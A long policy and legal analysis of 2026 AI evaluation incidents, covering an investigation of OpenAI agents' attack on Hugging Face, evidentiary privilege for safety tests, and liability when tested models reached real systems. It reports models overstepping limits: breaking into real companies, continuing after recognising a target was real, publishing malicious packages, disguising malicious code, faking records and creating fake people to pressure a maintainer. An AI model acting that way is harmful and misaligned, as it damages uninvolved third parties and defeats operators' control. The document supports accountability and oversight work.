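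The investigators also depended on an OpenAI product to read the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warned that this could weaken the investigation, Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one. The investigators noticed no lies from Sol but could not rule them out.

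With more time, the investigators could have checked more, though no team of realistic size could have read everything. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check. If OpenAI objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor, a model with downloadable weights could have run on OpenAI's own machines.

Wijk and colleagues concede part of the criticism. They write that they were aware they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this awareness affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They accepted the trade-off because they want companies to keep sharing information about misaligned models and think it very valuable to bring outsiders in early. They also found OpenAI forthcoming, and they stand by their substantive claims. METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflicts of interest it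 can't remove, and this admission is a good example of such disclosure.

Their reasoning is sound, within limits. Without their agreement, the public would have had little information about the agents' reasoning beyond OpenAI's report, and would probably not know about the faked records. But the same argument will apply to every later incident, and it favours the developer most when the incident is worst, because the developer then has the most reason to keep outsiders away. The result is a credible outside account of what the agents did, but not an independent investigation of OpenAI, which the terms did not allow.

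### What METR wanted, and what a public body could demand

METR published a more ambitious plan shortly before it signed the agreement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log cases where agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones thoroughly. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them in depth.

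| Access METR proposed in July | Access the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board from July 7 to July 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | None |
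| Retrain without parts of the data to find the cause (for the most thorough investigations) | None |

METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could give the public basic facts sooner. The August report fits the narrower kind. But The Decoder's account of the plan mentions no rule about who controls the published text, and better access wouldn't settle that. Later that year, METR got deeper access at Anthropic, but with heavier redaction.

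Some critics would prefer an investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The board sets the scope of its own investigations, and it can enter premises, inspect records and issue subpoenas. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical staff and may propose findings, but the board writes the report. It can also punish a company that misuses its role in an investigation. In 2024, the board cut off Boeing's access to information from its investigation of a panel that had blown off one of the company's planes, after Boeing gave reporters non-public details about the case.

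With powers like these, an investigator could have asked about June 27 without OpenAI's consent. It could also have demanded access to the research model, or at least required OpenAI to justify refusing it.

Even the transportation board has to protect trade secrets, but federal law lets it publish them to protect health and safety. It must first give the owner notice and a chance to comment, unless waiting would be dangerous. In evaluators' contract terms, the company has a right to notice but not a right of approval. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have argued that details of how it trained the research model should stay secret, but a public body would have decided.

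The board's final reports often take a year or more, and an AI company may release several new models in that time. However, the board usually issues a short preliminary report within about a month. METR and Redwood took four weeks from agreement to publication, so a public investigator could plausibly publish the basic facts as quickly and then keep working on the causes.

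## The Capital One breach report and legal privilege

While METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack for the public, CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers. American companies often hire investigators through their lawyers in this way, hoping to keep the report from people who sue them. Courts have ruled on this arrangement mostly in cases about data breaches. In the best-known decision, a court in 2020 ordered the bank Capital One to give its customers' lawyers the security firm Mandiant's report on a breach.

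No court appears to have decided whether a developer can withhold an outside evaluation of a frontier model. The breach cases and a 2026 ruling about hiring software are the closest guides.

### Two kinds of protection

In US lawsuits, the discovery process generally lets a party obtain any non-privileged information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, according to the law firm White & Case. An evaluator's NDA doesn't protect a developer from a court order to disclose such information, but attorney–client privilege and work-product protection can.

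Attorney–client privilege protects what a client and a lawyer tell each other for legal advice, but not the facts they discuss. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). An engineer can refuse to reveal what they told the company's lawyer about a faulty valve, but must still answer questions about the valve.

Lawyers sometimes need an expert to make sense of what a client tells them. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court held that attorney-client privilege could extend to an accountant working for a tax law firm, whose role it compared to an interpreter's. The privilege can apply when the expert helps the lawyer understand the facts well enough to advise the client, but not when the client wants the expert's own opinion rather than the lawyer's advice.

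In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff applied the same idea to a chatbot. He held that neither protection covered documents about the case that a criminal defendant had generated with Anthropic's Claude. According to Best Law Firms' *Court Rejects Attorney-Client Privilege for AI-Generated Documents*, Rakoff added that if the defendant's lawyer had directed this use, Claude might arguably have functioned like a highly trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent.

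Work-product protection applies to documents prepared because litigation is expected, even if the author isn't a lawyer. It is weaker than attorney–client privilege in one respect, because an opponent can sometimes get the factual parts of a document by showing that it substantially needs them and can't reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere.

The federal court in the Capital One case applied a two-part test to documents that could be useful both in court and in running the business. The company must prove that litigation was a real likelihood when it had the document prepared, and that the document would not have existed in essentially the same form without the litigation.

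### Why Capital One lost

Most of the facts come from *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, the June 2020 opinion in which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld a magistrate judge's order to produce the report.

Capital One signed a master contract with Mandiant in 2015. A January 2019 work order required Mandiant to respond to any security incident, analyse what had happened, help with repairs and write a final report. In July 2019 Capital One confirmed a breach and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Four days later Capital One, Debevoise and Mandiant signed a new letter agreement. It covered the same response, analysis and repair work on the same payment terms, but said that Debevoise would direct the work and receive the results.

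The bank first paid Mandiant from a retainer it had already provided under the old work order and classed as a "business critical" expense. When the retainer ran out, the bank paid from its cybersecurity budget and later relabelled the payments as legal expenses.

Mandiant delivered its report to Debevoise in September. According to the law firm Willkie (2020), the report then went to about fifty Capital One employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm. The bank's board also had a copy.

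Nobody seriously disputed that Capital One expected lawsuits when Mandiant started work. The bank lost on the second part of the test. It argued that Mandiant would have focused on repairs if the lawyers hadn't been involved, but the old and new agreements described the same work. The bank's only significant evidence of a difference was that the lawyers had directed Mandiant and received the report first. It also pointed to a separate internal report by its own security staff, which the court called relatively short and somewhat conclusory.

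The wide circulation hurt the bank indirectly. Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* notes that, in the magistrate judge's view, sharing the report showed that the bank had wanted it mainly for business and regulatory reasons, though sharing it did not necessarily waive work-product protection.

The existing contract probably mattered most, because it described to the judges the report that Capital One would have bought anyway. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020), the bank complained that companies would now have to choose between legal protection and the consultant who knows their systems best. Losing that consultant is a real drawback, since a new one takes longer to find the cause of a breach. But a company can avoid most of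 this problem by hiring the same consultant for two separate pieces of work.

### Separate investigations

The retailer Target did this after a breach in 2013. One Verizon team investigated how the breach happened for Target and the payment-card companies, and another worked for Target's lawyers. In 2015 a judge read the disputed documents in private and protected most of the second team's work. The plaintiffs could still get the first team's findings. They also got emails in which Target's chief executive had updated the board, because those gave no legal advice.

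Experian, a credit-reporting company, won the right to withhold its breach report in 2017, even though Mandiant, which wrote the report, had worked for the company before. Experian's outside lawyers had hired Mandiant for the new investigation and kept the full report from the company's incident-response team. This made it more believable that the report was for the lawyers.

Two companies failed with similar arguments in 2021. The law firm Clark Hill, which a client was suing over a hack, said its usual security vendor had investigated for business purposes while a second vendor worked for its lawyers. The court found little evidence that the first investigation had produced any findings. Clark Hill had also shared the second vendor's report, which included advice on improving security, with its IT staff and the FBI. The court rejected Clark Hill's *Kovel* argument because the law firm had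 wanted the vendor's security expertise, not help understanding legal advice.

Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, had its lawyers hire the investigation firm Kroll to find out whether a breach had occurred. The court denied work-product protection because Rutter's own witness testified to not having expected lawsuits at the time. It also rejected attorney–client privilege because Kroll had supplied facts and not legal advice.

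These cases depend on their specific facts, and none of the rulings binds courts elsewhere. But a company that needs an expert's report to run its business will usually have trouble withholding it, no matter who signs the contract. This makes it harder for a developer to keep release tests from plaintiffs, because developers routinely test nearly every major model before release.

### Courts and AI tests

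The closest ruling on AI testing favoured the company, Workday. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software and was rejected each time. His lawsuit alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. The plaintiffs asked for Workday's internal bias tests, including the data, code and results.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), the plaintiffs argued that any privilege covers communications about the data, not the underlying facts. Workday replied that the data was also protected because its lawyers had to curate it. A year later, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler agreed with Workday that the bias tests were privileged. Maatman, Brown and Underwood give the main reasons in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*: Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose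 was legal advice, and Workday had never sent the data to a regulator. Workday had also restricted access to people who needed the tests for legal advice.

The ruling leaves raw applicant data outside the privilege. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, Beeler relied on an older case holding that a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can reveal the lawyer's thinking. That reasoning is persuasive for the selection of data but less so for the results, because a finding that software rejects older applicants more often is mainly a fact about the software. The district judge nonetheless upheld the ruling in June 2026.

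A frontier developer would find it hard to copy Workday's arrangement for its main safety tests, because it uses them to decide whether to release a model and describes many of them in a public system card. IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* advises that a company can more plausibly claim privilege for red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) when lawyers need the results to advise on a particular law. General performance testing is harder to protect, and routinely adding a lawyer may not help. Favro's *AI Governance* contrasts *Mobley* with a 2025 copyright case involving OpenAI, in which the court ordered production of a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs because it was a business document.

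In at least one other case, a company's internal AI safety tests reached court. New Mexico is suing Meta over the safety of children on its platforms. The state complained in motions that Meta was refusing to produce all its chatbot records, according to Reportify's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. Meta later turned over red-team results from June 2025. Axios' *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* reports that an expert witness, Damon McCoy of New York University, testified that the chatbots had broken Meta's own content rules almost two thirds of the time. The tests were of a product that Meta had not released, according to the headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026).

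The first ruling on a frontier model's safety tests could come from San Francisco. In February 2026 the superior court there coordinated twelve cases alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous, according to *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?* (Austin, 2026). Pre-release test results would be an obvious thing for the plaintiffs to request.

A report given to plaintiffs may still be kept from the public. Capital One had to produce Mandiant's report under a protective order that limited its use. In separate California lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a federal judge refused to keep ChatGPT conversations linked to the shooting confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*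 (2026). Those were a user's conversations, not test results, but a developer that fails to keep an evaluation privileged could face a similar dispute over whether to make it public.

### One evaluation, arranged two ways

Suppose a developer asks a small evaluation firm to test how its new chatbot behaves in long conversations with people who have a serious mental illness. The firm runs 200 simulated conversations, and in nine of them the chatbot tells the simulated user to stop taking prescribed medication. A year after release, a real user who stopped taking prescribed medication sues.

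The legal evaluation begins after families of users of an earlier model have threatened to sue. The developer's outside lawyers hire the firm to help them advise the developer on its duty to warn users. The lawyers choose the scenarios, pay the firm and share the report only with three in-house lawyers. The developer's safety team runs its own tests to decide whether to release the model.

In the release evaluation, the safety team hires the firm. The results go to the managers who decide whether to release the model, and the firm publishes a report after the developer removes some confidential details.

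| Can the plaintiff obtain it? | Legal evaluation | Release evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's full report | Probably not | Yes |
| Scenarios, code and scores | Probably not, if the court follows *Mobley* | Yes |
| Transcripts of the nine conversations | Uncertain | Yes |
| Messages asking lawyers for advice about the findings | No | No |
| The safety team's own tests | Yes | Yes |
| Passages removed before publication | Nothing published | Yes, perhaps under a protective order |

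Privilege may or may not cover the transcripts, because a court could treat them either as part of the lawyers' analysis or as facts about the product. The plaintiff could also subpoena the firm directly, since it will have its own copies and notes.

The legal evaluation keeps its protection only if the company uses it to get legal advice. The company repeats Capital One's mistake if its lawyers send the report to the safety team and managers rely on it to approve the release. Houston Harbaugh advises companies to keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulatory compliance.

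The firm can publish nothing from the legal evaluation without the developer's consent, because the privilege belongs to the client. It probably can't say that it tested the model. It can publish whatever its contract allows from the release evaluation, and doing so waives very little privilege because that evaluation had little to begin with. An evaluator that wants to publish should therefore find out before signing whether its client is the safety team or the lawyers.

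If the developer published the legal evaluation, it would lose privilege for the published text but might keep it for related material. In 1987 a federal appeals court considered a book in which a lawyer described conversations with his client, Claus von Bülow. The court held that the book waived privilege for the conversations it disclosed. Privilege survived for the undisclosed conversations because von Bülow had not used the disclosed ones in court.

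Using a test in court puts privilege at much greater risk than telling the public that the test took place. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) describes a dispute over AI-based testing in which a party had to produce the prompts its lawyers had given to investigators or client witnesses to use. Prompts that the lawyers had drafted but no testifying witness had used stayed protected. So if the developer's witness told the jury that an outside firm had found the chatbot safe, the plaintiff would have a strong claim to the firm's prompts and the conversations that went badly. Beeler held that Workday did not waive privilege merely by mentioning its bias testing in a fact sheet.

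A developer could commission both evaluations and publish only the one with the better results. The plaintiff could still ask the company's staff under oath whether they knew that the chatbot gave this advice, because privilege doesn't protect the fact itself. But the lawyers may not have told anyone on the safety team, and the plaintiff has to know enough to ask.

### When an evaluator reads privileged papers

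Evaluators with deep access may see a lawyer's memo about a past accident or an expected lawsuit. A developer that shows such a memo to an outsider usually forfeits attorney–client privilege, unless the outsider is helping the lawyers in the way *Kovel* allows. Courts have generally applied this rule to outside financial auditors.

Work-product protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege. A company generally waives it only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way that makes an adversary substantially more likely to obtain it (K&L Gates, *Generative AI Data, Attorney-Client Privilege, and the Work Product Doctrine*, 2026).

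The leading case on auditors is *United States v. Deloitte* (2010). Dow Chemical had shown its auditor, Deloitte, documents about a tax dispute it expected to have with the government. The government argued that this waived work-product protection. An appeals court disagreed, because Deloitte wasn't a potential opponent in the dispute and its professional duty of confidentiality gave Dow reason to expect secrecy. The court also held that a memo written by Deloitte could contain protected work product if it recorded the thinking of Dow's lawyers. An evaluator's notes from a meeting with a developer's lawyers might be protected in the same way.

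An evaluator bound by a strict NDA closely resembles Deloitte. One that is free to publish what it learns is more like a route to the developer's opponents, so a developer's lawyers may cite the risk of waiver to insist on a veto over publication. They don't need a veto, because the contract could leave the evaluator in control of its conclusions and forbid it to disclose specified legal documents. Better still, the developer could keep legal advice out of the files it shares, since an evaluator mostly needs to know what a model did and how the company trained it, and seldom needs the lawyers' views.

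Sharing documents with a government evaluator carries a greater risk of waiver, because the government may later sue. In 1997 another appeals court held that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had waived both protections by giving documents to the Pentagon's audit agency, which was a potential adversary.

In *Mobley*, Beeler was not persuaded by the plaintiffs' argument that disclosing some 2023 test data to an external auditor had waived the privilege, which gives developers some encouragement. But Favro warns that wider distribution inside or outside a company can still defeat a privilege claim, so there is reason not to rely too heavily on that part of the ruling.

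### A special privilege for safety tests

Some industries have asked for a broader protection that would cover safety audits even if no lawyer was involved and nobody expected a lawsuit. They argue that it would encourage candour. If an engineer writes that a model could get someone killed, a jury may later see that sentence, and the company might respond by testing less or telling its engineers to write less down.

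Litigation over Meta's research on teenagers suggests that this fear changes what companies write. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* reports that a judge in Washington, D.C. found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research, specifically to limit Meta's potential liability. The judge denied privilege under the crime-fraud exception, which removes protection when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. In July 2026, the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to intervene, holding that the ruling was not a clear and indisputable error (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

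California judges took a different view. In January 2026, one held that the crime-fraud exception didn't apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users, according to Field's *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (2026). *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that in June a magistrate judge again protected the lawyers' messages but ordered Meta to produce more versions of a slide deck that the lawyers had wanted changed.

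A special privilege might have given Meta's lawyers less reason to interfere, because nobody could have used the research in court. But a company willing to suppress its research under the existing rules would probably use a wider privilege to hide more of it. Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reported that a judge had ordered Meta to re-examine its privilege claims on 300 documents. The plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation lawyers use to log withheld documents.

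American courts have mostly declined to create such a privilege themselves. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured crew member wanted records of a shipping company's safety meetings. The federal appeals court that covers California ordered the company to produce them, on the grounds that companies have plenty of other reasons to review safety before an accident. That argument applies even more strongly to AI developers, who need to know what their models can do in order to sell them and who lose money on a failed product even when nobody sues.

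Environmental law offers some evidence on whether a privilege would lead to more testing. Oregon passed the first state privilege for environmental audits in 1993, and about twenty states followed with privileges, immunity from penalties or both. Many of these laws withdrew the privilege if a company used it fraudulently or failed to fix the violations it found. In 1998 a study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little evidence that these laws had led companies to audit more. Companies could have written franker reports without doing more audits, but the finding weakens the claim that they will stop looking for hazards without a privilege.

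The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed the state privileges. Its 1995 policy instead reduced penalties for companies that found violations themselves, reported them promptly and corrected them. Rewarding disclosure this way seems a better model for AI than a privilege, which rewards a developer for keeping a hazard within the company.

If legislators want to protect frank analysis as well, they could copy a 2005 federal law on patient safety. It protects certain analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, but leaves the patient's medical records open to discovery. An equivalent for AI might protect an evaluator's opinions about why a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but leave the transcripts and scores available to an injured user. A broader privilege could have kept Meta's red-team results out of the New Mexico trial, and parents can learn much more from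 those results than from Meta's assurances.

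## Liability for tests that reached real systems

In July and August 2026, AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disclosed that models under test had acted against companies and people unconnected to the tests. Some of the tests ran in environments belonging to Irregular, a commercial security firm, where nobody had meant the models to reach the internet. UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access in its own tests. No court appears to have decided who must pay for harm from either kind of accident.

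### The tests at Irregular

After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The earliest was in April. Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, provided by Irregular, was online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

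In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and it kept going after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into another company but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

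Anthropic started the review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. The two organisations it could initially reach hadn't noticed anything. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a spokesperson declined to name the victims.

The other developers' disclosures came out over the next seven weeks. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website that shared a name with its fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. The AI Incident Database records that a Meta model exploited a vulnerability in a real third-party service. Google's disclosure came last. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reported that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, apparently without retrieving any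 information. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular then confirmed that all four developers' disclosures concerned the same issue, and that it had told the relevant developers in late July.

| Developer | What its models entered | When the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Systems of three organisations | July 24, from its own review | July 30 |
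| OpenAI | One website | July 29, from Irregular | August 4 |
| Meta | One outside service | Late July, from Irregular | August 5 |
| Google | Systems of three companies | Late July, from Irregular | Around September 18 |

Irregular normally checks that its fictional company names don't belong to anyone. According to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the check missed this domain because it wasn't widely known. The firm puts the rate of incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Testing a model before release takes at least thousands of simulations, so at a rate just under that limit, a firm that ran 3,000 per evaluation would have an incident about once every three or four evaluations.

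### What Irregular would not say

The Record reported on August 7 that Irregular had declined to say whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A spokesperson said that the investigation was ongoing and that the firm could not "go into further details," but did not cite client confidentiality.

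An NDA might explain Irregular's silence, and some evidence supports this. OpenAI's published contract excerpts make a supplier's work and the contract's terms confidential. Irregular later wrote that it had waited to post until its customers had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. It very probably knew about Google when it declined to answer, because it says it told the developers in late July. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted in August that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer, so anyone could have guessed at the company.

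But the inference is unproven, because a firm that feared lawsuits or was still counting incidents would have given the same answer. Confidentiality also wouldn't fully explain why Irregular's mid-August post gave no total. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the post used words like "several" and "a handful". According to the post, all relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google didn't confirm anything until about a month later.

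Irregular says it made sure the affected parties were told, so the delay mainly hurt others. For example, another evaluator with a similar setup would have had more reason to check that setup in early August if it had known that four developers were involved.

### UK AISI's tests

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between July 25 and July 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

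UK AISI had enabled internet access so the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify how the agents could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope.

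On July 28, security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on August 3 and the public a day later. Before publishing, it notified GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and alert the users they had contacted.

The harm was much smaller than in the Irregular tests, but the timing would make UK AISI's conduct harder to defend in court. UK AISI began these runs four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed that a model under test had attacked another company. UK AISI concedes that it did not revisit its judgment about internet access quickly enough as models improved.

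### Negligence

A victim would most likely sue for negligence. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, the victim would need to show that the defendant failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. The victim could sue the developer, the company that deployed the agent, or both, and the defendants could then bring claims against each other.

Irregular built the environment, chose the unlucky name and didn't notice the traffic. Anthropic supplied models without their usual safeguards and told them they were offline without checking. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that either company could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. The schedule might also affect liability. Irregular describes a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, and a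 developer whose release date forced that pace would find it harder to blame the evaluator for skipping a check.

A plaintiff would certainly quote Anthropic's statement that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In context, this describes an engineering habit of not assigning blame, so it is a weak admission of legal fault. US evidence rules also generally prevent plaintiffs from using a company's later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

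A company that lost data could link its loss to Irregular more easily than to a particular developer, because every test ran in Irregular's environment. Irregular says that models from different developers targeted the same domain. If several of those models took data from one company, that company might struggle to prove which developer's model caused which loss. However, Irregular probably has the least money of the defendants.

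The biggest obstacle to a negligence claim may be that many US states restrict such claims for purely financial harm. A company that hires investigators after a break-in has usually suffered no physical damage, and courts differ on whether lost or corrupted data counts as property damage.

Victims also begin with little evidence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes that the party that caused the incident held the main record of it and looked only after an unrelated event. Even an evaluator may not have the full record. UK AISI received only summaries of the models' reasoning from the developers' systems, and Lowenstein Sandler notes that AISI warned these may be less faithful than the original. Anthropic therefore probably holds the best evidence of whether Mythos 5 knew it was deceiving a real person, although a government ran the test.

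Under AB 316, a new California law on AI and civil liability, a defendant that developed or used an AI system can't escape liability by blaming the technology itself, according to Independent Tribune's summary. An evaluator uses the model it tests, so the law should prevent both Irregular and Anthropic from defending themselves in California by saying that Claude decided on its own to attack. Both could still argue that their conduct didn't lead to the injury or that somebody else shares the responsibility. AB 316 therefore doesn't settle the dispute between developer and evaluator, and the victim still has to prove that one of them was careless.

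### Hacking law and platform terms

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a poor fit for these accidents because it requires intent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish write in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. They suggest that a prosecutor or victim could use the statute's recklessness provision, arguing that it is reckless to give a capable model a hacking task, disable its safeguards and leave it some connection to the outside. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

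This theory has a gap because the provision requires intentional access. It applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. Robert Morris released his program to enter other people's computers. By contrast, Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew the models were online. UK AISI did know, but it had authorised attacks only on simulated networks. To win, a plaintiff would probably have to persuade a court that a model's intent counts as its operator's, or that setting up the test amounted to intending the access.

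The statute also bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, and developers would surely cite that bar. On August 5, a US appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed in a claim over Perplexity's shopping agents. But those agents were acting for human customers, so the ruling offers little guidance on a model that leaves its test environment.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons for every decision to reduce safeguards, since a documented risk analysis can rebut a charge of recklessness. This is good advice, but a plaintiff may be able to obtain the record, which would hurt the company if it showed that somebody had warned of the danger and been overruled.

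A breach of platform terms is easier to prove. GitHub confirmed that the agents in UK AISI's test had violated its terms of service, and Lowenstein Sandler thinks contract may be the most immediate basis for a claim in such cases. But a court would have to decide whether UK AISI was bound by terms that an agent had accepted without the institute's knowledge. Many American states have a law that lets software form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms, but UK AISI never authorised the agent to open the account. The claim would also belong to GitHub, so the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive would need another ground, such as misrepresentation, and would have to show a loss.

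### When the evaluator is a government

UK AISI is part of a British government department. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, people can sue the government in British courts for its employees' negligence much as they could sue a private employer.

An American victim would find it much harder to sue UK AISI in a US court. Foreign governments are generally immune there, and the exception for injuries and property damage in the United States is narrow. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), an appeals court held that the exception covers only wrongs that take place entirely within the country. It therefore rejected the claim of a Maryland man who said that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware from abroad. A test run from Britain would raise the same problem.

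Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, the US government accepts liability for its employees' negligence, but not for policy judgments left to their discretion. If CAISI had a similar accident, the government could argue that allowing internet access was such a judgment. It would have more trouble making that argument about a misconfiguration that nobody noticed.

If immunity protects the evaluator, the victim has more reason to sue the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have no immunity, though they would reply that UK AISI designed and ran the test. A developer that provides a model without filters may therefore want an indemnity more from a government institute than from a private firm.

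### Claims and enforcement so far

*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on September 30 that OpenAI faced a suit over its agents' attacks. Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had said earlier that he did not plan to sue.

State governments have been more aggressive. In August, 15 state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California sued the company on November 16. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation and compensation for people who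 lost money. Neither theory requires the kind of intent that the federal hacking statute does. The state alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted copies. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

Smalley's account of the complaint doesn't mention Irregular or UK AISI. As of mid-August, neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had told regulators or whether any victim was considering legal action. A settlement would probably come with its own NDA, so Irregular or its customers could pay a victim without anyone else hearing of it. Because the victims' names are secret, any of the victims' customers whose data was in the database may not know they have something to complain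 about.

*Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that frontier labs should not be exempt from liability. Bessent argued that the best guarantee of safety is to make companies liable for what they build.

### How a contract moves the loss

Contract terms can shift the cost of a victim's claim from the evaluator to the developer, or the other way round. An indemnity lists the claims it covers and usually specifies who runs the defence and who approves a settlement. Exclusions commonly remove claims that arise from gross negligence or from breaking agreed security rules. A liability cap is often set at the fee for the work, and careful drafters state whether it also limits the indemnity. Insurance pays up to the policy's limit if the policy covers the loss.

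Suppose a small firm charges a developer $300,000 to test a model. The firm has $500,000 of its own and $1 million of insurance. During the test, the model enters a shipping company's systems, and the shipping company loses $4 million. A court finds the developer and the firm equally at fault and lets the shipping company collect the full $4 million from either. This example ignores legal costs.

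1. The contract says nothing about third-party claims. Each side should bear $2 million, but the firm and its insurer have only $1.5 million between them. The firm goes bankrupt and the developer pays the other $2.5 million.

2. The firm indemnifies the developer, but a cap limits everything the developer can recover from it to the $300,000 fee. If the victim collects from the developer, the developer pays $4 million and gets $300,000 back from the firm's insurer. If the victim collects from the firm first, the cap is useless, because the victim never agreed to it. The firm goes bankrupt as before.

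3. The developer indemnifies the firm without a cap, except where the firm broke the agreed containment plan. If the exception doesn't apply, the developer pays everything. If it does, the result is the same as with no indemnity.

| Contract | Developer pays | Firm's insurer pays | Firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No terms on third-party claims | $2.5 million | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Capped indemnity from the firm, victim collects from the developer | $3.7 million | $300,000 | Nothing |
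| Capped indemnity from the firm, victim collects from the firm first | $2.5 million | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Indemnity from the developer | $4 million | Nothing | Nothing |
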